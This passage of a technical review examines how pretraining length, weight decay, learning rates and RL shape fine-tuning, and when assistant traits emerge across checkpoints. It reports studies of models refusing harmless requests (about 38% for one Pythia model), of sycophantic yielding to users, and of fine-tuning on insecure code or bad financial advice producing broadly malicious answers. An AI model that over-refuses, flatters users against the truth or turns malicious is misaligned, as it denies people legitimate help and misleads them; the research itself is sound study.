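Averaging also improved OLMo-1B, before and after quantisation. Springer and colleagues found a reversal in the same run after instruction tuning. Fine-tuning the averaged model would take little compute and would test whether averaging also helps after instruction tuning.

Quantisation can't replace that test, because rounding the weights doesn't train the model. Later training can also change a model's robustness. In SmolLM3, training on long documents reduced the damage from quantisation, mid-training on reasoning data greatly increased it, and SFT and preference training reduced it again.

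### Stronger weight decay

Weight decay pulls the weights $\theta$ towards zero by subtracting $\eta\lambda\theta$ from them at each training step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. With $\eta = 4 \times 10^{-4}$ and the common choice of $\lambda = 0.1$, each step removes 0.004% of each weight.

In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) compared models that differed only in the strength of weight decay during pretraining. They used the Llama 2 and OLMo 2 architectures and fine-tuned each model separately on six reasoning datasets, with three passes at a fixed learning rate. The table gives the best weight decay strength they tried.

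| Model | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter | Best for base loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 0.5B | 10 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, 1B | 20 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, 4B | 80 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 30 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 210 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five groups, the best fine-tuned model came from a higher strength than the best base model did. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the same strength was best for both, but Han and colleagues tried only three strengths there (0, 0.1 and 1.0).

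The longest runs give the clearest case of a worse base model fine-tuning better. Weight decay strengths of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 gave base losses of 2.609, 2.621 and 2.706, and average accuracies of 61%, 60% and 56% on five commonsense benchmarks. After fine-tuning on reasoning, the models with strengths of 0.3 and 1.0 both outperformed the one with 0.1, even though their base scores were worse. Han and colleagues say that weight decay doesn't seem to affect base accuracy, but a fall of 5 points is hard to dismiss.

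The model with a strength of 0.1 came from an earlier study, so its training may have differed in other ways. The longer OLMo 2 runs used a warmup-stable-decay schedule while the shorter ones used cosine, so the extra tokens may not fully explain the drop in the best strength from 1.0 to 0.3.

The general pattern is better supported. Han and colleagues produced 216 fine-tuned models from the shorter OLMo 2 runs by varying the learning rate, batch size and weight decay used in fine-tuning. Stronger weight decay in pretraining still gave better results when they chose the best fine-tuning settings for each base model. They report a similar advantage when they fine-tuned on a mixture of ordinary instructions and safety examples and measured how harmful the models' answers to 100 malicious requests were.

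Han and colleagues mainly measured how well the models learned new tasks, whereas SAM's main benefit was less forgetting. Some of the models that learned the reasoning tasks best also lost more accuracy on the commonsense benchmarks, so a developer who cares about both learning and forgetting would need to plot the frontier between them for weight decay as well.

### Smaller learning rates in fine-tuning

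Most developers start from a base model that someone else pretrained, so they can change only the fine-tuning. For example, they can use smaller learning rates, which reduced forgetting in experiments by Rofin and colleagues. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, measured how smaller learning rates affect accuracy by fine-tuning three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters on medical calculations. The general score averages tests of instruction following, mathematics and coding.

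| Model | Medical score at $10^{-6}$ | General score at $10^{-6}$ | Medical score at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | General score at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 62.0 | 54.6 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 78.4 | 57.8 | 54.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 | 67.3 | 55.1 | 26.6 |
| Average | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |

The smaller rate cost 2.4 points on the medical task on average and preserved 31 points of general ability. For Qwen2.5-3B it cost 5 points on the medical task, which some developers wouldn't accept. Lin and colleagues also found that a small rate doesn't always prevent forgetting completely. Their theoretical limit on forgetting, for a fixed improvement $\Delta$ on the new task and a step size $s$, has the form

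$$\text{forgetting} \le k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2 s.$$

Smaller steps shrink only the second term, so the theory doesn't guarantee that forgetting will disappear.

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) tested larger models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to use software tools, a smaller learning rate and batch size lowered its score on the new task by 1 point but preserved 9 more points of general ability. The tradeoff was worse for bar-exam questions. The best setting gained 23 points but lost 10 points of general ability, and limiting that loss to 3 points reduced the gain to 7.

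Developers also have to test general ability at every setting they try, which adds work to tuning. Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign that would take less work to measure, but neither the distance the weights moved nor the loss on the new task identified the runs that forgot badly. Most of the lost ability was in writing code, solving mathematics problems, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. Scores on multiple-choice tests such as HellaSwag and Winogrande stayed fairly steady. The OLMo-1B study of catastrophic overtraining used tests of that kind to measure general ability, so it may have underestimated how much its models forgot.

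Both Lin and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues showed that a developer can often avoid severe forgetting. Neither group compared checkpoints from one pretraining run, so their results don't show that a smaller learning rate would make the latest checkpoint the best one to fine-tune.

### Choosing a base model

Base scores are still useful for ruling out poor models, since a better base loss usually went with better fine-tuned performance in Han and colleagues' experiments. But when base scores are close, the higher-scoring model can be worse after fine-tuning, as the AdamW model was despite its 0.3-point lead over the SAM model. A developer choosing between close candidates should fine-tune each one at several learning rates and compare the frontiers. Developers usually set the peak learning rate, decay length and weight decay for a new pretraining run by base loss alone, but they should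 compare close options for these settings in the same way.

The evidence for these pretraining methods is thin above 1 billion parameters. Watts and colleagues tested neither SAM nor their learning-rate changes on larger models. Han and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter models had only 20 tokens per parameter, so they weren't overtrained, and even their longest runs had less than a twentieth as many tokens per parameter as OLMo-1B. Results for larger models come mostly from quantisation, apart from the 8-billion-parameter models pretrained without decay. Watts and colleagues also leave open whether flatter base models do better in RL or preference training. Even at 1 billion parameters, they applied SAM after only one amount of pretraining, so nobody knows whether it would stop a later checkpoint of that size from becoming worse to fine-tune than an earlier one.

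## Reinforcement learning from early and late checkpoints

Most of the evidence on how pretraining length affects post-training comes from supervised fine-tuning, where the model always has an example answer to imitate. In RL, the model learns only from its own attempts, so a checkpoint that never solves a problem may learn nothing from it. RL therefore depends heavily on how much pretraining came first, though in mathematics the necessary amount can be surprisingly small.

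### Rewards for correct answers

In RL with verifiable rewards, the model writes several attempts at each question and a program checks their final answers. Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Suppose four attempts at a question receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct attempt gets a score of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, and the question contributes nothing to training.

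If a model has a probability $p$ of solving a question, at least one of 32 attempts will succeed with probability $1 - (1-p)^{32}$. This is 48% when $p$ is 2%, but only 3% when $p$ is 0.1%. An early checkpoint could therefore go through nearly all of its RL run without a correct answer to learn from.

### The pass@k measure

Researchers measure how close a model is to solving a problem with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If $c$ out of $n$ attempts at a question are correct, the estimate is

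$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is $1 - 56/252$, or 78%.

Benchmarks average pass@$k$ over many questions, so two models with the same pass@1 can have very different scores at large $k$. A model that solves every question 10% of the time has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@32 of 97%. A model that always solves a tenth of the questions and never solves the rest scores 10% on both. RL could improve the first model much more, because every question would give it some correct answers to reinforce.

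In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) applied RL to checkpoints on artificial tasks that combine several simple skills. Some checkpoints had mastered every skill separately but still didn't improve under RL, because they never produced a complete solution during training. After a modest amount of supervised training on combining the skills, RL brought large gains. Qu also warns that pass@k can mislead, because a model will eventually guess the right answer if there are few possibilities, and no finite number of failures proves that success is impossible.

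The barrier comes from all-or-nothing rewards rather than from RL itself. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026), rewarding only the final result left answers that started with almost no probability where they were, but rewarding the intermediate steps too made them more likely. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that detailed, accurate rewards can teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows.

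### RL after 4 billion tokens

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of RL across checkpoints. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, 20% of which were high-quality mathematics, and saved checkpoints along the way. They then trained each checkpoint with RL alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by RL, continuing each run until it stopped improving.

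The training questions came from OpenMathInstruct, which has an average of 23 worked solutions per question. For the main comparison, SFT used one randomly chosen solution per question. RL used only the final answer and a small reward for correct formatting, with 32 attempts per question.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, RL raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18% at the 4-billion-token checkpoint, which is 4 tokens per parameter, or a fifth of the compute-optimal ratio. By 10 billion tokens, RL alone had a higher pass@1 than SFT alone and about the same as SFT followed by RL, although the RL-only post-training provided no worked solutions.

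The 18% comes from a successful run. For checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some random seeds brought no improvement, and Bansal and colleagues reported the runs that worked. According to a blog post about an earlier version of the study, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), they ran four seeds on the earliest checkpoints and reported the best.

The failures are also hard to notice during training. At 4 billion tokens, a good seed and a bad one had nearly identical training rewards, but on new questions the bad one earned only about 0.1, the reward for correct formatting. It may have memorised answers to the training questions, since training made ten passes through them. The problem disappeared by 10 billion tokens.

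RL's advantage over SFT depends on how many worked solutions are available. When Bansal and colleagues used all of the roughly 23 solutions per question, SFT alone beat RL on pass@8 and pass@32, and SFT followed by RL had the best pass@1. They reasonably consider this much data unrealistic in many fields, but the SFT that RL outperformed was deliberately limited. Each RL run also took several days, compared with a few hours for SFT.

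Bansal and colleagues didn't decay the learning rate before post-training each checkpoint. At 4 billion tokens, the learning rate was still about 99% of its peak, so a model trained on the same number of tokens with a fully decayed learning rate might have done better. This makes the early success of RL more convincing, but the differences between checkpoints reflect both extra tokens and a falling learning rate.

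### More attempts per question

When rewards are rare, letting the model try each question more often gives it more chances to earn one. Bansal and colleagues compared 5 attempts per question with 64 on two sets of questions, one that a base model usually got wrong and one that it solved more often. Both settings ended at similar scores, but 5 attempts took much less compute to reach them, especially on the hard questions.

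This is less surprising given that trying more questions finds successes at least as well as trying one question more often, unless the supply of questions is limited. At a 2% success rate, 64 attempts at one question have a 73% chance of including a correct answer. The same 64 attempts spread over about 13 questions, 5 per question, would produce a correct answer to 1.2 questions on average.

### Harder problems and the pretraining data

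RL was less effective on MATH, a dataset of competition problems. According to the blog post, RL alone improved pass@1, pass@8 and pass@32 by 5 to 10% at each checkpoint, but it always scored lower than SFT or SFT followed by RL.

Bansal and colleagues tried two changes to pretraining. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning made the gain from RL much larger, and RL then matched SFT. Increasing the model to 4 billion parameters, with the original 50 billion tokens, raised scores before and after RL but did not increase the gain from RL.

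They conclude that targeted data matters more than model size for how well RL works. But the larger model had only 12.5 tokens per parameter, so it was short of data for its size. Its pretraining still took more than three times as much compute as the run with extra mathematics, so adding the data looks like the better use of compute. However, more than a billion of the added tokens were solutions to problems written in the style of MATH, so the benefit may not extend far beyond such problems.

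Qi and colleagues similarly found that the benefit of RL depended on data. Without continued pretraining on mathematics, their model sometimes did worse after SFT and RL than after SFT alone. RL helped more as they added mathematics tokens.

### Predicting whether RL will work

Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k afterwards, and they suggest using the base score as a low-compute forecast of the score after RL. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because both scores tend to rise over a pretraining run and would be correlated even if RL added the same amount at every checkpoint. The base score also can't explain why some seeds failed, since they started from the same checkpoints as the successful ones.

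Sampling a few hundred attempts at each question is a sensible way to test whether a checkpoint is too weak for RL. If the model never succeeds, the developer probably needs easier questions, some SFT or more relevant pretraining data before starting RL.

### New solutions or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. The second effect, called sharpening, raises pass@1 but, at large $k$, leaves pass@k unchanged or lowers it.

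Bansal and colleagues saw both results from the same checkpoint. Applying RL directly raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When they applied SFT first, it raised pass@32 substantially, and RL then raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so the model had little left to discover during RL.

The results from Qi and colleagues fit that explanation. They used different questions for SFT and RL, and RL after SFT clearly raised the share of mathematics problems solved within 16 attempts. So SFT doesn't always lead to sharpening. But after about four passes through the RL questions, this share fell even as the model's correct answers became more consistent, which suggests that long RL runs can cause sharpening too.

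### Damage to general ability

SFT lowered scores on six benchmarks unrelated to mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while direct RL left them essentially unchanged. Using all the worked solutions didn't prevent the drop.

Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, but SFT also used a learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-5}$, 40 times RL's $10^{-6}$. Given what Rofin and colleagues found about learning rates and forgetting, part of the 4 to 8 points may come from SFT's higher learning rate. RL also included a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. An SFT run tuned to preserve general ability would be a fairer comparison.

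Another experiment gives some support to the idea that RL itself protects the model. At each step, Bansal and colleagues applied the average of an RL update and an SFT update. This preserved general ability about as well as RL alone and gave the best pass@32 at every checkpoint among recipes with one solution per question. Pass@1 was lower than with either RL or SFT alone. However, averaging also halves the SFT update, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of RL from that of smaller steps.

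### Longer pretraining and faster improvement

The public collection of OLMo 2 models trained on mathematics covers a longer range of pretraining, up to 200 billion tokens. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment behind it in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, although they count 14 checkpoints and the collection has 15. The pretraining data was 70% mathematical web text. For each checkpoint, they decayed the learning rate over 5 billion tokens, then ran SFT for one pass through about 860,000 worked solutions, followed by RL on 24,900 problems.

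Shen and colleagues described each RL run with a straight line,

$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + B\,(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $C$ is the compute spent on RL, $R_{\text{ref}}$ is the score at a chosen amount $C_{\text{ref}}$, and $B$ is the gain from each tenfold increase. As an invented example, suppose an early checkpoint has a score of 20 and a slope of 4, while a late one has a score of 35 and a slope of 8. After ten times as much RL, they would score 24 and 43, so the late checkpoint's lead would grow from 15 points to 19.

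On 500 held-out problems, checkpoints with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and the relationship became tighter as RL continued. The slope of the score over RL training rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. More pretraining therefore gave RL a better starting point and seemed to make it work faster.

The decay slightly favoured the early checkpoints, because its 5 billion tokens added almost 50% to the first checkpoint's training data but only 2.5% to the last one's. The later checkpoints still scored higher, which makes the trend more convincing.

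The trend in slopes is harder to interpret because improvement under RL tends to follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, faster in the middle and slow again near the ceiling. A late checkpoint may improve faster only because it starts closer to the steep part of the curve. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the slope depends on where a checkpoint starts, and describe the mathematics results as early evidence.

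They had much more data from chess, where they pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then trained them on puzzles with RL. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, pretraining loss predicted the ranking of final scores almost perfectly at high RL compute, with a rank correlation of −0.99. The correlation between the slope and the logarithm of pretraining tokens was 0.84.

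The researchers could also use chess to see what RL changed. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves. In the larger models, pass@16 hardly changed.

Shen and colleagues conclude that starting RL from a weakly pretrained checkpoint brings limited gains. Bansal and colleagues' success with RL on a checkpoint at 4 billion tokens is consistent with this, because they measured how far RL could take each checkpoint without fixing the total compute. Their result therefore doesn't show that stopping pretraining early is a good use of compute. In the chess experiments, pretraining was the better use of a small compute budget. As the budget grew, the best share of compute for RL in the 20-million-parameter model rose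 from 5% to 32%.

### RL before and after mid-training

In October 2026, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA ran a small test on a much larger model in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*. They compared a Nemotron base model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, with the same model after 100 billion tokens of mid-training on software engineering. Both versions went through the same SFT on 100 billion tokens and then 20 steps of GRPO.

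The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, where models must fix real software problems, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, where they must work in a command line.

| Test and measure | No mid-training, after SFT | No mid-training, after RL | Mid-training, after SFT | Mid-training, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, pass@1 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 63.2 | 63.0 |
| Terminal-Bench, pass@1 | 23.0 | 20.8 | 24.2 | 23.2 |
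| Terminal-Bench, pass@8 | 46.1 | 39.3 | 44.9 | 46.1 |

The mid-trained model kept its lead of about 2 points on SWE-bench Verified. The most striking difference is the fall in pass@8 on Terminal-Bench without mid-training, but that fall amounts to only six of the benchmark's 89 tasks.

RL didn't improve pass@1 for either model. Singhal and colleagues say that 20 steps with one seed are too few to measure what RL adds, and that the test shows only that the advantage from mid-training persisted through the start of RL. They also kept only the RL questions that each model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. This makes training efficient, but it removes the questions on which one model would have received no reward, where a difference between checkpoints should matter most.

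In the wider experiments, base-model measures such as loss on held-out code improved with mid-training but didn't predict results after SFT reliably enough to guide decisions. A short, fixed SFT run was a better predictor.

### Whether reversals should occur under RL

Neither Bansal and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues report that longer pretraining makes a model worse after RL. But their longest pretraining runs used about 50 and 200 tokens per parameter, respectively, while OLMo-1B got worse after SFT only beyond roughly 2,350. Their runs were far too short to rule out a similar decline after RL.

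Qi and colleagues pretrained somewhat further, to 320 tokens per parameter, and applied SFT before RL. Their scores on reasoning outside mathematics fell slightly late in pretraining, and the fall was larger after RL than after SFT alone. With only one answer per problem, however, the score after RL was flat (28.2 and 28.3). This is weak evidence that reversals can persist after RL, and no evidence that RL causes them.

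The proposed mechanism suggests that direct RL should be safer than SFT. If RL barely changes general ability, the greater sensitivity of later checkpoints matters little. The usual pipeline is less safe because it runs SFT first, so RL starts from a model that SFT may already have damaged.

Sharp checkpoints could still hurt RL by making its updates unstable. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) describes models that had too much SFT and then barely improved under RL, despite large gradients. Nobody has shown that too much pretraining has the same effect. Running RL directly on late checkpoints of OLMo-1B or SmolLM3, and comparing the results with SFT runs that reach the same target score, would test both possibilities.

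### From mathematics to assistant behaviour

Most of what developers want from an assistant can't be checked against a correct answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a program mostly can't check whether a reply is helpful, so developers use a reward model instead. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) notes that research on how models change during RL has concentrated on mathematics and code, where "correct" has a clear meaning.

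Some tasks fall between the two. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a judge model checks each reply against a list of criteria with positive or negative weights. A reply to a medical question might gain points for recommending a doctor and lose points for guessing at a dose. Eight poor replies would usually get different scores, and the model being trained could learn from the least bad one.

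An early checkpoint might start improving as an assistant before it could improve at mathematics, because an assistant's reply can earn partial credit without being a complete success. But partial credit helps only if the scores are accurate. A reward model trained on fluent replies from finished assistants may score an early checkpoint's broken replies inaccurately, and RL would then reinforce the ones it scored too highly.

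The mathematics results also provide little evidence about consistency. Solving 18% of word problems shows that a model has learned something, but a safe assistant must refuse dangerous requests far more reliably than that. For behaviour like this, pass@1 matters much more than pass@32, and the bad seeds at 4 billion tokens are a particular concern because their training rewards looked normal.

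## How early in pretraining assistant behaviour can be trained in

RL can start to improve a model's answers to word problems after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, and a program can check those answers. It is harder to tell when a checkpoint can first be trained into an assistant, partly because "alignability emerges" can mean different things.

The claim that assistant behaviour can be trained in at a given checkpoint could mean that the model represents the relevant traits, so that its internal activity differs between, say, honest and dishonest text. Researchers can test this without post-training the checkpoint. The claim could also mean that a fixed post-training recipe produces the wanted behaviour, and testing that requires post-training every checkpoint.

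In the strongest sense, assistant behaviour has been trained in only if it carries over to new situations. Testing this requires tasks unlike the training examples. The checkpoints compared must also do equally well on familiar tests, because otherwise one that learned more from the post-training would seem to generalise better.

Most of the evidence so far is about representation.

### Traits in the model's activations

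*Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined all 360 checkpoints of Amber. At every layer, a language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations. Qian and colleagues recorded the activations for sentences that differed in one respect, such as whether they were true. They trained a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations, on four fifths of the sentences and tested it on the rest. They repeated this for toxicity, privacy, stereotypes and small spelling changes.

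The probes' accuracy rose early in pretraining and then only fluctuated. This shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. A probe with thousands of inputs can also detect differences in wording that have little to do with honesty.

Qian and colleagues therefore tested whether the same information could change a model's behaviour. At the checkpoint halfway through pretraining, they subtracted the average activations for untruthful text from the average for truthful text. They then added the difference to the activations of AmberChat, the fine-tuned version of the model, while it answered questions. The share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 39% to 73%, compared with 70% when they calculated the difference from AmberChat's own activations. AmberChat's MMLU score fell by about 3 points.

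Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, used a similar method on 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. A persona vector is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a character trait. The traits they studied were evil, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the truth), impoliteness and humour.

Base models don't reliably follow an instruction to play a part. The researchers instead described a character called Alex, who either had the trait or had its opposite, and let the checkpoint continue a text about what Alex would do in some situation. A judge model scored the continuations for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept only those that passed on both. If $\bar h^{+}$ is the average activation at one layer over the texts that show the trait, and $\bar h^{-}$ is the average over the opposite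 texts, the persona vector is

$$v = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}.$$

To test the vector, they added it to the activations $h$ at that layer while a model answered neutral questions:

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the typical length of an activation in the model being steered, so $c = 0.1$ would mean a push a tenth that long. The vector works if the answers show more of the trait with the push than without it.

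Working trait vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining (about 13 billion tokens, or 2 tokens per parameter). They may exist earlier, but the method only works on checkpoints that can write coherent text. The evil vector reached full strength by about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector hardly worked even at the end of pretraining.

Vectors from early checkpoints could also steer the finished instruct model, although later ones generally worked better. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but this is still far above chance, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always have a similarity near 0. The vectors changed most in early pretraining and then stabilised. Their content also changed. For example, the texts behind the evil vector came to include more sadism.

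The results on Apertus 8B were similar but less clear. Its earliest public checkpoint comes 1.4% of the way through pretraining, too late to test for such an early start. Vectors from that checkpoint worked on the checkpoint itself, but evil vectors taken before the model had trained on 13 trillion of the run's 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished instruct model.

The effects were also modest in absolute terms. In one comparison, steering with the evil vector raised the average evil score from 1.5 to about 13 out of 100.

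### Why representing a trait is not enough

Moskvoretskii and colleagues didn't post-train the early checkpoints, so their results can't show that a post-training recipe would work on those checkpoints. When a vector from an early checkpoint steers the finished model, that model supplies the grammar, the knowledge and the habit of answering questions, all of which took far more training to develop. Representing a trait also helps a model predict ordinary text. For example, a model needs some representation of cruelty to predict what a villain in a novel will say next, but having one doesn't mean SFT could reliably stop the same checkpoint from being cruel.

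A model's representations and behaviour can differ greatly when it comes to sycophancy. Huang and Cai (2026) measured sycophancy at 741 checkpoints from 30 training runs in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*. They gave each checkpoint a short moral dilemma and a verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable", written as if the model had already given it. The user then either stated the opposite opinion or made a neutral remark. They measured yielding as how much more often the model changed the verdict after the opinion than after the remark.

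In Olmo 3 7B, yielding was 24 percentage points at the end of the main pretraining stage and rose to 59 points within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when instruction data entered the mix. By then, the sycophancy vector had been present for trillions of tokens. In Apertus 8B, yielding stayed low throughout pretraining and rose from 10 to 27 points only with SFT. A third model family, K2-Horizon, yielded from its first public checkpoint. So the behaviour seems to depend more on when a run introduces certain data than on how many tokens the model has seen.

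Post-training also determined which questions a model gave in to pressure on. Huang and Cai tried to predict these questions for six finished models from earlier versions of each, after accounting for how the earlier version answered without pressure. Predicting from the base model removed at most 15% of the remaining error, while predicting from the model's own DPO checkpoint removed 85% to 98%. A base model can therefore have a general tendency to give in without having the particular weaknesses of the assistant later trained from it.

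Refusal shows a similar split between pretraining and post-training. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that probes can already detect harmful requests in base models, and that post-training doesn't consistently improve detection. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that the directions a model uses for moral judgement formed during pretraining and changed little towards its end. The direction that controls refusal was mostly new after post-training, with a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest forerunner in the base model.

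### Safety recipes on early and late checkpoints

Nobody seems to have applied full instruction and safety training to a series of closely spaced pretraining checkpoints and measured refusal, harmlessness or honesty at each one. The studies of OLMo-1B measured instruction following and general ability, and Huang and Cai tested pretraining checkpoints without post-training them.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, came closest to testing this. They wanted to know how the last 500 million tokens of pretraining affect later training, but they applied the same post-training to OLMo-2-1B checkpoints at 49 billion, 504 billion and 4 trillion tokens. They used SFT on 100,000 instruction examples, some of which demonstrated refusals, followed by DPO on 60,000 preference pairs that weren't aimed at safety. They measured refusal on three sets of harmful requests by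 looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". A trained classifier agreed with this method on at least 97% of answers.

After SFT, the 49-billion-token checkpoint refused 87.6% of harmful requests, even though the models trained from it could do very little else. They scored about 25% on MMLU, the same as guessing, and after DPO they followed all the instructions in only 17% of prompts on a test of simple, checkable instructions. A Pythia model of the same size, taken at about 50 billion tokens, refused 84.3% after the same SFT and an extra 500 million tokens of web text.

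Refusing is probably one of the easiest assistant behaviours to learn, because the model only has to recognise a kind of request and produce a familiar phrase. It may do so too often. The Pythia model also refused about 38% of the prompts in a test of safe or borderline requests that look harmful. A study of successive checkpoints should therefore report refusals of harmless requests too, because otherwise a checkpoint that refuses nearly everything would look the best aligned.

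A large difference in refusal between early and late checkpoints appeared after DPO. Each checkpoint in this comparison was first trained on another 500 million tokens of web text. After the full recipe, the 49-billion-token model refused about 57% of harmful requests, down from 89.5% after SFT, while the 4-trillion-token model still refused about 85%. A developer who tested refusal only after SFT would conclude that 49 billion tokens are enough and miss the later drop.

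Two checkpoints from one run can't show when the improvement happened, and the learning rate was also much lower at the later one. The comparison is still the best available evidence that a fixed safety recipe works better after more pretraining.

Other safety studies vary something other than the amount of pretraining. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares twelve released versions of Olmo 3 7B, from the finished base model onwards. On SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, the share of unsafe answers fell from 39.0% in the base model to 3.9% in the final instruct model. Applying RL directly to the base model gave shares from 10.3% with instruction-following tasks to 55.7% with general ones, so the recipe matters a great deal even when the checkpoint is the same. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varies when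 safety data enters pretraining and gives each resulting model the same post-training recipe.

### Assistant habits from coding examples

If a base model already contains something like an assistant, fine-tuning on a narrow task might be enough to bring it out. A 2026 experiment on Olmo 3 7B gave some evidence for this. The researchers started from the checkpoint after midtraining and trained a LoRA update on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the Allen Institute's SFT data. They looked for habits that the fine-tuned model had and the base model lacked, such as telling upset users that their feelings are valid, presenting both sides of an issue, using bold type and refusing harmful requests.

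They originally aimed to remove these habits by deleting the examples responsible for them. They ranked the examples in several ways, including with a judge model and with estimates of each example's influence on the habit. Deleting the top 10% or 25% and retraining generally worked no better than deleting examples at random. Ranking did help in a separate test where half the data was harmful financial advice. Deleting the examples that the judge picked out there reduced broadly misaligned answers from 18.7% to zero.

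The researchers then trained only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems. Most of the assistant-like habits still appeared. Refusal was the main exception, but it came back when the coding data also included the examples most closely linked to refusal.

One explanation is that any assistant-style example shifts the model into a character that has the other habits too. But the coding answers were written in the style of an assistant, so the model could have learned those habits from their tone and phrasing. Deleting the most obvious examples wouldn't prevent this if every example contributed a little.

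One reader of the experiment also pointed out that Olmo 3's midtraining data resembles its SFT data, so the starting checkpoint had already been trained on a good deal of assistant text. Another reader tried to reproduce the result for bold type. In the original experiment, 29% of the base model's answers and 96% of the fine-tuned model's contained bold type. In the replication, the base model's figure was 69%, possibly because the questions were different. Removing bold type from the right training data also seemed to help in the replication, whereas the original researchers found no effect.

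They had partly addressed the first objection by repeating some tests from a checkpoint before midtraining. By their measure, 0.6% of that checkpoint's responses were assistant-like, compared with 14.5% after midtraining. With four times as much fine-tuning, the earlier checkpoint became a coherent assistant with mostly the same habits, but narrow data reproduced the full dataset's results less well than it had after midtraining.

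So midtraining made assistant behaviour easier to bring out, but wasn't strictly necessary. As with sycophancy in the same model, the change coincided with new data, so Olmo 3 is a poor run for measuring how many tokens of ordinary text a model needs before it can be trained into an assistant.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues offer a general account that would explain these results. To predict stories, interviews and forum posts, a model has to track what different characters believe and want, and how they talk. Post-training then works like evidence about which of these characters the Assistant is. For example, training on code with hidden security flaws can make a model express a wish to harm people, because someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general. This change doesn't occur if the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure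 code, since the same answers no longer suggest malice.

Applied to successive checkpoints, this account predicts that narrow fine-tuning should have wider effects as pretraining continues. An early checkpoint that can't sustain a consistent character should learn only what the examples demonstrate. A later one should also pick up the habits that usually go with them. For a habit that appears at a rate $H$, the spread from coding data could be measured as

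$$\text{spread}(t) = \frac{H(R_{\text{code}}(\theta_t)) - H(\theta_t)}{H(R_{\text{full}}(\theta_t)) - H(\theta_t)}.$$

Suppose the habit appears in 5% of a checkpoint's answers before fine-tuning and 85% after the full recipe. The spread is 0.25 if coding data alone raises the habit to 25%, and 0.875 if it raises it to 75%. The persona selection model predicts that the spread will start low and rise towards 1 over pretraining. A spread as high in early checkpoints as in late ones would suggest that the habits come from the style of the coding answers.

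The account also predicts that the characters in the pretraining text will affect the finished assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* supports this, since adding descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data made the post-trained assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of badly behaved ones made it behave worse.

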